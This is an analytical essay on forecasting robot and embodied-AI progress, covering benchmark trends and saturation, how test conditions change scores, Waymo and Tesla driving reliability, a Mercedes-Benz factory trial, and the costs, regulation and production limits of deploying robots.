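By Playground's current ratings, the leader's odds of beating π0 had reached about 11 to 1 by late August 2026, after doubling about every six months since October 2024. Extending that trend to 23 November gives about 16 to 1, but the actual odds were 104 to 1. Using the conversion above, the trend would have predicted that about 3% of the hardest tasks would be completed, and the actual figure was 10%. Extrapolating from only the most recent year would have made the forecast worse, because the odds had grown just 2.4-fold in that time.

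The leaders would have been just as hard to predict. In June, two dedicated robot models were competing for first place on RoboArena, another real-robot test. The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build* reports that Nvidia's model led for two days before Spirit AI's model overtook it by 1,924 points to 1,881. Google's SayCan had instead used a general language model in 2022 to divide a job into steps for other software to carry out, and Epoch AI still expected such models to contribute mainly to planning and understanding. Robot models tuned on data for the task got the best results on harder tasks.

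Anthropic's July results would have supported this view. Under direct control, the best model completed about one in twenty kitchen trials, and no model got a collapsed humanoid to its feet. On a real robot dog, no model completed a loop of the office corridors.

But the same results gave some reason to expect improvement. Mythos Preview had just ended a plateau of three models, and adding a simple cursor had multiplied its success with the arm fivefold, so its low scores were partly due to missing information about where things were. Berman and colleagues wrote that the gap in reliability was closing with each generation, and they expected future models to do better. A careful forecaster in August could have given language models a fair chance of catching up within a year or two, but could not have predicted September or November from the scores.

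### Why the new models improved

Playground argues that the main cause is that AI companies have begun training their language models specifically for robots. It infers this by elimination, because coding ability doesn't fully explain the newer models' robot ratings. The models control robots by writing code, and among 21 of them, those with better coding scores usually had higher robot ratings (rank correlation 0.81). Playground fitted this relationship to models released before October and applied it to the newer ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's rating was 382 points higher than its coding scores predicted, and Claude Fable 5.2's was 190 points higher.

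Even a forecaster who had known GPT-6.2 Astra's coding scores in advance would have underestimated its odds ninefold. When Playground also controlled for an index of general ability, the two models were still 362 and 186 points above the trend. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro stayed close to the trend, which suggests that the cause is specific to certain companies. Playground acknowledges that no one can yet identify the cause from public results.

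Williams emphasises better spatial reasoning. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it showed three-dimensional models that Astra had made of a house, a circuit board and a car's transmission. Unlike earlier language models, Astra could also specify the exact positions that a robot's gripper should move to. Anthropic's experiments support this explanation, because the aids that helped most were the cursor and a compass reading, which both show where things are. Most other visual aids, such as depth maps, made little difference. This explanation is compatible with robot-specific training, which may have produced the better spatial reasoning.

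A frontier series can also steepen when a different type of model takes the lead, even if no type is improving faster than before. Suppose dedicated robot models start high and improve slowly, while language models start low and improve quickly. The record follows the dedicated models until the language models overtake them, then rises at the language models' faster pace. Playground's data fit part of this account, because dedicated models have stayed on the slower two-year trend while language models have taken the top two places. If this account is right, the steep pace could last as long as language models keep improving quickly.

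GPT-6 Astra led the RoboDojo benchmark only briefly, however. By late September, a dedicated model from the start-up Simate was in first place, according to 智东西's *让AI研发下一代机器人！成立三个月登顶物理AI评测榜单，押注Physical RSI* (2026). In October, a specialised system beat Astra by 46.58 to 28.97 on a related test, according to 雷峰网's *登顶 RoboDojo-Agent，Manifold AI 流形空间给「机器人自进化」技术路线立标杆*.

Simate used an automated AI research system to help develop its model, so advances in general AI may speed up dedicated models too. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robot models to follow the training approach that worked for language models, with large-scale imitation of examples followed by trial and error in simulation. If so, the slower trend for dedicated models may not last.

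These explanations disagree about how long the fast pace will last. Robot-specific training could bring a quick gain that fades once companies have made the easy improvements, or it could be the start of a long period of scaling. The table combines Playground's two paces, using the conversion inferred above, to show how much depends on this:

| Months at the fast pace, then the slower pace | Hardest tasks completed after one year |
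|---|---|
| 0 | 24% |
| 3 | 43% |
| 6 | 65% |
| 9 | 81% |
| 12 | 91% |

New releases should soon narrow this range. By late February 2027, three months after Playground's article, the fast pace would bring the record rating to about 2,360 and the slower pace to about 2,120. That 240-point gap is smaller than the 281 points that two models added in eight days, so a single strong or disappointing release could still make the wrong pace look right.

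## What robot benchmarks measure and what happens when they saturate

Nobody can check Playground's forecast for the hardest tasks on RoboDojo-RC unless someone is still running the test in late 2027, which is doubtful. The test comes from Robocurve, a start-up that scores robot models independently because, its founders say in Y Combinator's *Robocurve*, laboratories otherwise evaluate their own models. Robocurve reportedly shelved the test in November 2026 after a score of 97% on the easiest tier, which has six of the 18 tasks. The best language model then still failed about nine in ten of the hardest tasks.

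### What a ceiling does to a trend line

Improvements are hard to measure near the top of a benchmark. Going from 98% to 99% halves the failure rate, which is a large gain for a working machine. Detecting that gain reliably takes about 2,300 trials of each model, compared with 356 to tell 60% from 70%. Converting the scores to log-odds straightens an S-curve but doesn't remove sampling noise. A result of 98 successes in 100 trials is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, so the last points before saturation contain little information about the slope of the trend.

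Once a benchmark saturates, researchers move to a harder one, where scores start low again. Suppose a model scores 95% on the old benchmark and 20% on the new one. The 75-point drop comes entirely from the change of tasks, so a forecaster can't fit a single trend line to scores from both.

Running several older models on the new test would link its scores to those from the old test. Ho and colleagues used such overlaps to put 38 text benchmarks on one scale. Doing this for robots means running hundreds of extra trials on systems that may no longer interest their developers. According to NVIDIA, most robot benchmarks also have a fixed set of tasks, which their makers rarely update because creating new ones is tedious.

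### How often benchmarks saturate

The best recent figures on saturation come from text benchmarks. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 of them and distinguishes saturation from stagnation, in which the best models are statistically indistinguishable but still score far below the ceiling.

The index exp(−*R*²) measures how close the leading models' scores are, where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by its standard error. The index is close to 1 when the models are almost level. It was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks studied, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors.

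Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The trend with age was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference to saturation, though only four benchmarks had private questions.

The share of 29 in 60 is less reliable than it looks. The formula doesn't include the ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, it also treats a test of 10,000 questions as if it had only 100, which makes differences between models look less certain. When Akhtar and colleagues counted every question, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although their ranking hardly changed.

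Their finding about size is probably the most useful one for robotics, because larger tests kept separating models for longer and robot tests are small. But a small test can still separate models if their scores are far apart. The five leading entries on NVIDIA's RoboLab range from 46.2% to 86.0%, so the benchmark is far from saturated by this formula.

Benchmark scores can start improving again after a plateau. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) uses a large public collection of results in computer vision and language processing to illustrate three patterns: steady growth on the image test ImageNet, a lasting plateau on the video test UCF101, and a plateau followed by a burst on the PROTEINS test. Anthropic's models followed the third pattern on the navigation tasks, where three models made little progress before Mythos Preview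 did much better. During a plateau, a forecaster can't tell from the scores whether it will last or end in a burst.

### LIBERO and its harder variant

LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and Physical Intelligence's π0.5, both score over 90% on it, according to *ρ Robotics Harness Optimization*. LIBERO-PRO uses altered versions of the same tasks. When the alterations affected object positions or the task itself, π0.5 averaged 12.83% and OpenVLA scored zero. Much of their success on the original test therefore seems to have depended on familiar layouts and instructions.

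On the full variant, however, OpenVLA scores 47.6%. Wizwand's *Robotic Manipulation on LIBERO-Pro (test)*, a leaderboard of published results, breaks down the scores from April 2026 by type of change:

| System | Wording changed | Objects changed | Positions changed | Task changed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 97.2% | 93.0% | 0% | 0% | 47.6% |
| π0.5 | 95.8% | 96.0% | 20.8% | 0.8% | 53.3% |
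| ABot-M0 | 97.1% | 82.5% | 7.1% | 22.3% | 52.2% |
| PRTS | 97.0% | 82.3% | 24.3% | 31.5% | 58.8% |

None of OpenVLA's four scores is close to its average. Scores in the first two columns can rise only a few more points, so nearly all further progress has to come from the last two. OpenVLA scored zero in both, which leaves a forecaster no starting point for extrapolation. π0.5 and ABot-M0 also have similar averages, although ABot-M0 completed 22.3% of trials with a changed task and π0.5 completed almost none.

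### One model with scores from 10 to 82%

By October 2026, LIBERO-PRO was close to saturation too. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a report by SenseTime and partners, tested GPT-6 Astra on twelve simulated benchmarks. When a benchmark included training demonstrations, the model could study them first and write notes, reference movements and code for its own use. On most benchmarks, it could also take up to ten times the official number of steps. Under these conditions, it scored more than 95% on the LIBERO tests and 81.9% on RoboDojo.

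The RoboDojo score depended heavily on those conditions:

| How GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot | Success rate on RoboDojo |
|---|---|
| Setting joint angles directly | 9.7% |
| Setting the gripper's position, one move at a time | 15.6% |
| Reviewing moves proposed by π0.5, four at a time | 25.8% |
| Using notes from demonstrations | 29.7% |
| Using notes and reviewing π0.5's moves | 54.2% |
| Using notes, with up to ten times as many steps | 81.9% |

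The odds of success rise about 25-fold between the second row and the last, with the same model. On Ember-0, the odds rose 2.87-fold from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, so the change in conditions raises the odds about as much as three such generations would. If models kept improving at the Ember-0 pace, a forecaster who started from the 15.6% success rate would predict any given milestone at least six months later than one who started from 81.9%. At Playground's slower pace, the difference would be about three years, using the same conversion from ratings to task success as before.

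Both starting points are valid, but they measure different things. The extra steps help because GPT-6 Astra often detects a failed grasp and tries again. When it could continue past the official limit, it succeeded in about three quarters of the RoboDojo trials it had not finished by then. The notes help most when the test resembles the demonstrations. Chen and colleagues designed one group of eight RoboDojo tasks to combine familiar skills with unfamiliar instructions. The model had no demonstrations of those tasks and did worse on them than on any other group.

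The Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) covers the same model and again reports different figures. Astra and π0.5 together completed 48% of trials on a subset of RoboDojo. On DexJoCo, a test of dexterous robot hands, the pair succeeded in 5 of 10 trials, whereas the SenseTime team reported 87.3% for Astra with notes and extra steps. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) counts five recent reports of this kind and considers them a partial account of the model's abilities because each focuses on particular benchmarks or settings.

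### What the usual tests leave out

Most of these benchmarks come from a period when developers trained robot policies by imitation. The SenseTime team points out that this affects which tasks get into a test. Someone has to collect successful demonstrations, so designers usually choose tasks that a robot can already be shown to do. A trend line through scores on such a test covers the physical work that was easiest to demonstrate and may overestimate performance on the rest.

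The automatic check for success can also differ from what a person would want. In one task from BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated test of household activities, the robot cooks bacon. The check counts the bacon as cooked once its temperature has passed a threshold, even if it later burns, and the robot doesn't have to turn off the stove. A check can be too strict as well. In another benchmark, a robot told to put three condiments in a box fails if the soy sauce and vinegar bottles aren't upright, though the instruction doesn't include that requirement.

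Many simulators also pause while the model computes. On RoboDojo, the official limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of robot movement, but GPT-6 Astra needed an average of 55 minutes of computation. Even on a LIBERO test where it succeeded more than 97% of the time, each trial took nearly an hour and cost about a dollar. Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026) reports that in Galbot's running test, 30 seconds of running took 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours. None of the five attempts at an obstacle course reached the finish.

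To test what happens when time keeps passing, the SenseTime team built a simulated flat and gave the model no demonstrations. In one trial, GPT-6 Astra watched an egg cook and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. But the burner wasn't off until about 90 seconds later, and by then the egg had charred. In another trial, the robot left the refrigerator open for nearly eight minutes while it carried fruit to the table. It had closed the door by the end, so a check of the final scene would have missed the problem. These are a few selected failures, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

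### Perfect scores and zeros in the same average

The differences between tasks were largest on real robots. Without demonstrations, GPT-6 Astra picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials. It folded cloth in 2 of 4 trials on one robot arm and completed 9 of 23 navigation and search trials on a wheeled robot. It failed to insert a plug in all 11 attempts across three robots.

Together, these results give 28 successes in 56 trials, or 50%. That figure depends on how many trials the researchers gave each task, and it would have been higher with more trials of picking up rigid objects. The zero for plugs is also uncertain, because eleven failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 24%. Extra attempts were less useful here than in simulation because mistakes could stop the hardware. Two of the three attempts on one arm ended in a collision fault.

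Artificial Analysis' simulated humanoid test has the same number of trials for every task, but its average also mixes easy tasks with hard ones. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting parts from a conveyor and walking to a goal. In 90 trials of loading a dishwasher, all the models together got only five dishes into the rack.

This mixture makes a forecast from the average too high. Astra's 61 successes consisted of 40 in the four perfect tasks and 21 in 50 trials of five others, with none in the tenth, the laundry task. Suppose that the odds of success double repeatedly on the five middle tasks, that these are equally hard, and that the other five stay as they are:

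| Doublings of the odds | Forecast from the 61% average | Forecast task by task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 70% |
| 2 | 86% | 77% |
| 3 | 93% | 83% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 90% |

The task-by-task forecast stops at 90% until a model succeeds at the tenth task. Its weakness is the small number of trials. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, and ten failures with one as high as 26%, so some apparent ceilings and floors may not be real.

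Playground avoids part of the problem by counting the tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time. Perfect scores on easy tasks then can't make up for failures on hard ones. But a task that improves from 0% to 70% doesn't affect the count, so progress can build up unseen and then appear suddenly.

### From single steps to a whole job

Robots' Last Exam tests models on complete jobs, such as making a latte, from grinding the beans to pouring the milk. Its designers started with 5,070 tasks from a database of occupations, so their choice of jobs depended less on what robots could already do. To confirm that every job was possible, they ran a reference program that could read the simulator's internal state, which the tested models could not.

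The first round had 16 jobs in eight simulated workplaces. All nine models scored zero when they controlled a two-armed robot on wheels, 新浪科技 reports. In an easier version, they controlled two free-floating grippers and a movable camera, with no joints or base to manage. Claude Fable 5.2 then completed five jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. The ranking was reversed in Artificial Analysis' humanoid test, where Astra completed 18 more trials than Fable. Each model attempted each job only once, but the choice of test could plausibly determine which company a forecaster expects to lead.

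Programming and file work, such as processing camera images to see details better, made up 38% of Fable's tool calls, while Astra made none of these calls. Fable took about five hours per job on average.

The designers also split the jobs into 80 steps and tested each from a correct starting position. Opus 5.5 completed 48.75% of these steps but only 2 of the 16 jobs. 新浪科技 attributes the gap to small errors that carry over into later steps, such as loosely packed coffee or a crooked cup. Such errors surely happen, but the gap would be at least this large even if each step succeeded or failed independently. With an average of five steps per job, a model that completes each step 48.75% of the time would finish about 3% of jobs. Opus did somewhat better, probably because its successful steps were concentrated in the easier jobs.

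The same test could support very different forecasts. Opus appears to be halfway to the ceiling on step scores, but it scores 12.5% on whole jobs, and with a robot body it has no successes to extrapolate from. Zero successes in 16 jobs is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 17%.

### Harder tests have fallen quickly too

These zeros are not evidence of lasting limits. Among the systems listed above, the best published LIBERO-PRO score for changed positions was 24.3% in April 2026. GPT-6 Astra nearly saturated the whole test by October, though with more steps and preparation. On RoboLab, π0 completed 6.4% of trials, and the leading entry now completes 86.0%. XDOF expects Ember-0 to saturate soon, less than three months after GPT-6 Astra scored 19.6% on it.

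ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, is an even faster example from outside robotics. When it launched in 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to R&D World. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. Akhtar and colleagues had named the ARC-AGI series among the expert-made benchmarks that resisted saturation.

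These cases are a good reason not to predict years of failure from a low first score. They don't establish a typical time to saturation, because people write more about benchmarks that saturate quickly than about those that stay hard. The fastest gains also came in simulations and games that pause while the model computes its next action. Jammed plugs and overheated motors limit how often a real robot can try again, and a faster model would solve only part of that problem.

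Robots' Last Exam can test how much the robot's body holds models back, because it includes the same jobs with a robot and with floating grippers. If the next generation completes more jobs with the grippers but still none with the robot, better planning alone was not enough. If both scores rise together, the robot scores of zero in November 2026 were a poor guide to how close models were to completing a first job.

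## From laboratory scores to working robots and self-driving cars

Driving has the longest record of any embodied task outside the laboratory. Google began testing self-driving cars on public roads in 2009, and by 2026 robotaxis from its sister company Waymo were driving millions of miles a week with nobody at the wheel. That makes driving the best case for comparing a rising reliability score with the growth of a working service.

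### Miles between disengagements

Tesla's Full Self-Driving software steers, brakes and accelerates while a person supervises. A disengagement happens when the driver takes over or the software gives up control. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* used the distance between disengagements to estimate a 50% time horizon for driving, the same measure METR uses for software work.

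The calculation counts an hour of driving without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task. If disengagements come at a constant rate and are *k* minutes apart on average, the chance of driving for *t* minutes without one is

e^(−*t*/*k*)

If disengagements occur at a constant rate, with an average of *k* hours between them, the probability of driving for *t* hours without one falls to one half when *t* = *k* ln 2, or about 0.69*k*. METR gave city and highway miles equal weight and assumed speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. A car that averaged 100 miles between disengagements would therefore average 2.5 hours between them, and its 50% time horizon would be about 1.7 hours.

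On this measure, the time horizon of Tesla's software doubled about every 20 months, or 0.6 times a year. METR found a doubling every two to six months on software, mathematics and science questions. Over two years, the time horizon would grow 2.3-fold at Tesla's rate and 64-fold if it doubled every four months.

The growth rate is more reliable than the time horizon itself because an error in the assumed speeds would change every time horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. Changes in who drives, and where, are a more serious problem for the growth rate. METR's data came from the Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with records from two apps, so they cover only drivers who chose to take part. METR notes that people may use the software only in conditions they know it can handle. If drivers took better versions onto harder roads, the data would understate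 progress. Drivers may take over out of impatience as well as danger, so a change in their habits would look like a change in the software.

METR's larger concern is that Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla. Waymo doesn't publish the data needed for the same calculation. It has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but METR could not tell how to interpret the claim. The 20-month doubling time therefore describes only Tesla's system, and the best self-driving cars may have improved at a different rate.

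### From road tests to a robotaxi service

Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, eleven years after Google's first road tests and three years after the claim about interventions. Waymo (2023) counted two collisions serious enough to report to the police in its first million miles without a human driver.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in five metropolitan areas. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95% lower.

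The second figure is based on only three Waymo crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes over that distance. A count that small is compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Earlier figures were 85% after 56 million miles (eWeek, *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*) and 94% after 220 million (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update*, 2026). A constant crash rate could easily have produced this apparent improvement.

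Injury crashes are common enough to give clearer evidence, and Waymo's rate relative to human drivers has changed little. In December 2023, after 7.1 million miles, Waymo reported a rate 85% lower than that of human drivers. After its total mileage had grown 38-fold, the reduction was 82%. The cities and the human benchmarks changed in between, so the cars may still have improved. But a forecaster who used the growth in miles to measure driving ability would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

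Better software may also be unable to prevent some of the remaining crashes. Waymo counts crashes whoever was at fault, and nearly half of its injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles. Its rate of these collisions was only 48% lower than that of human drivers, compared with 96% lower for collisions at intersections. If most of the front-to-rear collisions were other drivers hitting Waymo's cars from behind, this part of the crash rate can't keep halving.

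The comparison with human drivers also depends on the city. Waymo's injury-crash rate was similar in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Phoenix (0.56), but the human rate was more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo's rate was therefore 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 71% lower in Phoenix.

The service's growth rate has not been stable either. eWeek reports that weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, so they doubled about every five months. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) gives the total miles driven through September 2025. Together with the later totals, it implies about 3.6 million miles a week over the following six months and 3.9 million a week from April to June 2026. These totals leave out newer cities, so the whole service probably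 grew faster, but growth in the established cities had slowed sharply.

The record is also limited to particular kinds of road, and Waymo became dependable partly by choosing where its cars would drive. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have criticised the data because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and because the human benchmarks leave out freeways.

### Which robots had left the laboratory

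Other robots have also become reliable first where conditions are controlled or forgiving. In their February 2026 survey for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain rated the best available robot on each of 14 tasks. They excluded robots that follow a fixed script or a remote operator, as most industrial robots do.

| Level | What robots have shown | Tasks at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
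| Significant limits in the laboratory | Individual skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in the laboratory | Most of the task, with reasonable reliability in controlled settings | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Real work in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
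| Production deployment | Commercial work that meets safety and quality standards | Picking varied items in a warehouse, navigating underwater |

All three navigation tasks reached one of the top two levels, but only one of the eleven manipulation tasks did. Rivière and Denain explain this difference by pointing out that navigation tolerates more error. A robot can be 10 cm off course when crossing a room, but not when grasping a glass. Navigation also doesn't require managing contact forces, and navigation skills learned in simulation carry over to the real world more reliably than manipulation skills do.

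In a controlled task, DYNA's laundry robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a success rate of 99.4%. In commercial use, the company's robot folded over 200,000 towels in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. Performance held up outside the laboratory, but the napkins and towels were simple and uniform. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded 95% of the time when folding T-shirts and shorts, and 75% of the time with harder items such as jeans. In a shoe-lacing test, Google DeepMind's robot succeeded in 70% of trials in the easy version and 40% in the messy one, even though the messy version had more training data.

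This is why Rivière and Denain consider transfer the main bottleneck. Unlike a warehouse, a home changes constantly, and its owner won't want to retrain the robot after buying new pans. Even robots that had worked in unfamiliar homes had not been tested on some ordinary changes, such as a dishwasher that is nearly full or food that has dried onto a plate.

Google DeepMind (2026) reported that a model can adapt to a new robot body from a few hours of data. If so, retraining on this little data could avoid part of the problem by letting an installer tune a robot to each site. That might be practical for a factory with 50 identical stations, but it would be harder to justify for a single kitchen that changes every week.

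Recent training on the exact task doesn't guarantee reliability either. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes household-style challenges, such as spreading peanut butter, for which people demonstrated the task hundreds of times by remote control. Physical Intelligence's robot still averaged only about 52% on these challenges, compared with more than 99%, and possibly 99.9%, for warehouse picking.

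That gap of 48 to 480 times as many failures reflects the choice of tasks and the working conditions as well as the quality of the robots. The man who set the challenges chose tasks that he expected to be beyond current methods, and he told Scientific American that he had wildly underestimated what robots could do without a sense of touch. Warehouse owners, by contrast, choose tasks that suit the robot. Amazon's picking robot, Vulcan, also works in an area without people and signals for help when it can't handle an item, so its reliability depends on the building and the staff as well as the robot itself.

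### The trial at Mercedes-Benz

In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported a 96% success rate for humanoid robots on working car production lines. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the trial in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. One DeepMind model kept track of the job while another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, moved the arms and hands.

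The same model's laboratory results varied much more. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the model closed a toolbox lid in 93% of trials, moved a hanging mug to a table in 75% and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. The earlier model scored zero on the toolbox and dustpan tasks, so there was no trend to extrapolate for either.

Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of extra training markedly improved the robots' performance and that it dropped only slightly on the real factory line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). If so, this is good evidence that laboratory results can hold up in a factory when a company prepares for one narrow task. It is weaker evidence that skills transfer to new tasks, because the robots had trained for this one.

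The companies called the trial a proof of concept. According to 凤凰网, they did not disclose how long the task took, how many trials the robots made or how fast the line was moving. Without these details, the 96% success rate is hard to interpret. If the robots succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, their true success rate could be from about 80% to 99.9%. If they succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the range would be about 95% to 97%. Speed matters too, because a robot that takes three minutes to do a one-minute job on the line can't yet replace a worker, even if it rarely fails.

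What the 96% success rate means also depends on what counted as one task. If a container holds ten brackets and 96% is the rate per bracket, the robot would fill only about 66% of containers without a mistake. If 96% is the rate per container, the robot placed about 99.6% of brackets correctly. The first reading implies ten times as many misplaced brackets as the second.

### From 96% to 99.9%

A robot that succeeds 96% of the time fails 40 times in every 1,000 attempts. At 99.9%, the upper estimate for warehouse picking, it fails once. To get there, the failure rate has to fall by a factor of 40, which is about 5.3 halvings (log₂ 40).

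A forecast then depends on how long each halving takes. Tesla's distance between disengagements doubled every 20 months, which is the same as halving the failure rate per mile. The two-year trend in Playground's robot index has a doubling time of about five months. If failure rates fell at these speeds, the waiting times would be:

| Improvement in success rate | Failures fall by a factor of | Halvings | At 20 months each | At five months each |
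|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% to 99.9% | 480 | 8.9 | 15 years | 3.7 years |
| 90% to 99.9% | 100 | 6.6 | 11 years | 2.8 years |
| 96% to 99.9% | 40 | 5.3 | 9 years | 2.2 years |
| 99% to 99.9% | 10 | 3.3 | 5.5 years | 1.4 years |

Neither pace is a safe assumption for the brackets. The slower one comes from supervised driving on open roads, which Tesla can't redesign. A factory can change its bins, move its cameras and send the same brackets through thousands of times a week, so performance there may improve much faster.

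The five-month pace is probably too fast, because it measures the odds of beating a rival rather than of finishing a task. Under the rough conversion used earlier, which is based on Playground's forecasts, the odds of finishing a task would double about every eight months. Going from 96% to 99.9% would then take about three and a half years. That conversion comes from success rates between about 10% and 90%, and nobody has checked it close to 100%.

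Successive halvings of the failure rate also need not take equal time. Engineers usually fix common faults first. If one awkward bracket causes half of all failures, a new gripper pad might halve the failure rate in a week. If the rest come from fifty rare causes, such as glare at a certain hour or a bracket bent in transit, the next halving could take years. Waymo's injury-crash record hardly changed relative to human drivers while its mileage grew 38-fold, which suggests that a service can expand without further regular halvings.

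However, a company may not need the robot to reach 99.9% on its own. Suppose the robot fails 40 times per 1,000 attempts but notices 39 of those failures and calls a person each time. Only one mistake per 1,000 attempts then reaches the line, even though the robot's success rate is still 96%. Vulcan's calls for help work this way. The company uses staff time to correct failures instead of waiting for a better model, so useful deployment can come years before the date in the table.

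Whether a robot is worth using depends on how long its failures take to fix. Suppose a worker needs 15 seconds to pick a bracket and five minutes to fix each robot failure. At a 4% failure rate, fixing failures takes an average of 12 seconds per bracket, so the robot saves only 3 seconds of labour. At 0.1%, it takes 0.3 seconds, and the robot saves nearly all of the labour. A small rise in the success rate, here from 96% to 99.9%, can therefore determine whether the robot is worth buying.

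Proving such reliability also takes time, though testing can go faster in a factory than in a laboratory. To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.1%, a robot needs about 3,000 successes in a row. That would take 50 hours at one attempt a minute, but five months at 20 trials a day, a typical pace for careful laboratory testing.

### Speed and cost

Benchmarks rarely include the speed a job requires. Rivière and Denain found that robots typically took three to ten times as long as people. They don't consider this the main obstacle, because a robot can work about 20 hours a day. In that time, a robot working at 40% of human speed does as much as a person does in an eight-hour shift. Figure's package-sorting robot took about four times as long as an average worker, so it would do about five hours' worth of human work a day.

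Working long hours can make up for a robot's slowness if the work can wait, as laundry can, but not on a production line, where a part has to arrive before the next car does. A robot with a given success rate and speed could therefore be ready for one job and years away from being ready for another.

Slow robots also cost more per task. Figure's humanoid costs about $130,000. If it lasted three years and worked 20 hours a day for 300 days a year, the purchase price would be about $7 per hour of operation. At a quarter of human speed, the work a person does in an hour would cost $29, before maintenance, electricity and supervision. These assumptions are generous, since few humanoids have yet worked such hours for years.

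Rivière and Denain estimate that a $20,000 home robot could find a large market if it folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90% reliability. A cleaner in the US costs an average of $175 a visit, so a household that replaced weekly visits with the robot would recover its price in a little over two years. The household could tolerate a failure rate a hundred times that of the best warehouse robots, because a badly folded shirt does little harm. But the robot would have to handle far more kinds of objects than warehouse robots do.

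### Approval to work near people

A company may need regulators' permission to use a robot, even one with a high success rate. In California, a robotaxi company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to run cars without drivers, and another from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. Regulators can also withdraw permission after a single event, and a trend in average performance doesn't predict when that will happen. In October 2023, the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, then Waymo's main American rival, after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian.

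Regulators care most about rare, severe accidents, and these take the longest to measure. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so even Waymo's 271 million miles are too few to compare death rates precisely. Robots that share a room with workers face a similar problem on a smaller scale. Vulcan avoids it by working where there are no people. Even an emergency stop is difficult for a humanoid, because a robot that balances on two legs may fall on someone when its power is cut.

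### How many robots factories can build

Even if a model could do most manual work tomorrow, manufacturers would still have to build enough robots to run it. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (April 2026), Denain and Rivière estimated that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids, 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. Humanoid output was doubling every six months. They distrust this trend because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Extending it to 2031 gives about 75 million humanoids a year, which shows how large a forecast based on a short exponential trend can become.

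The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into enough force to lift a limb. The world makes about 3 million of one type each year, and Denain and Rivière's humanoid design needs six. Even if all of them went into humanoids, manufacturers could build only about 500,000 robots a year. If humanoid output keeps doubling at its current rate, it would reach that limit in about two and a half years.

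The limit should rise as suppliers expand. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and under very strong demand it could grow 10 to 30 times. More dexterous hands would lower the limit, since a humanoid with many finger joints might need three times as many reducers. New factories take 6 to 9 months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant can take 6 to 10 months.

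Past emergencies also suggest how quickly production can grow. In the most comparable cases, including American tank production in the Second World War and drone production after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a surge in demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. American tank output, for example, went from growing 2.6-fold a year to 4.5-fold.

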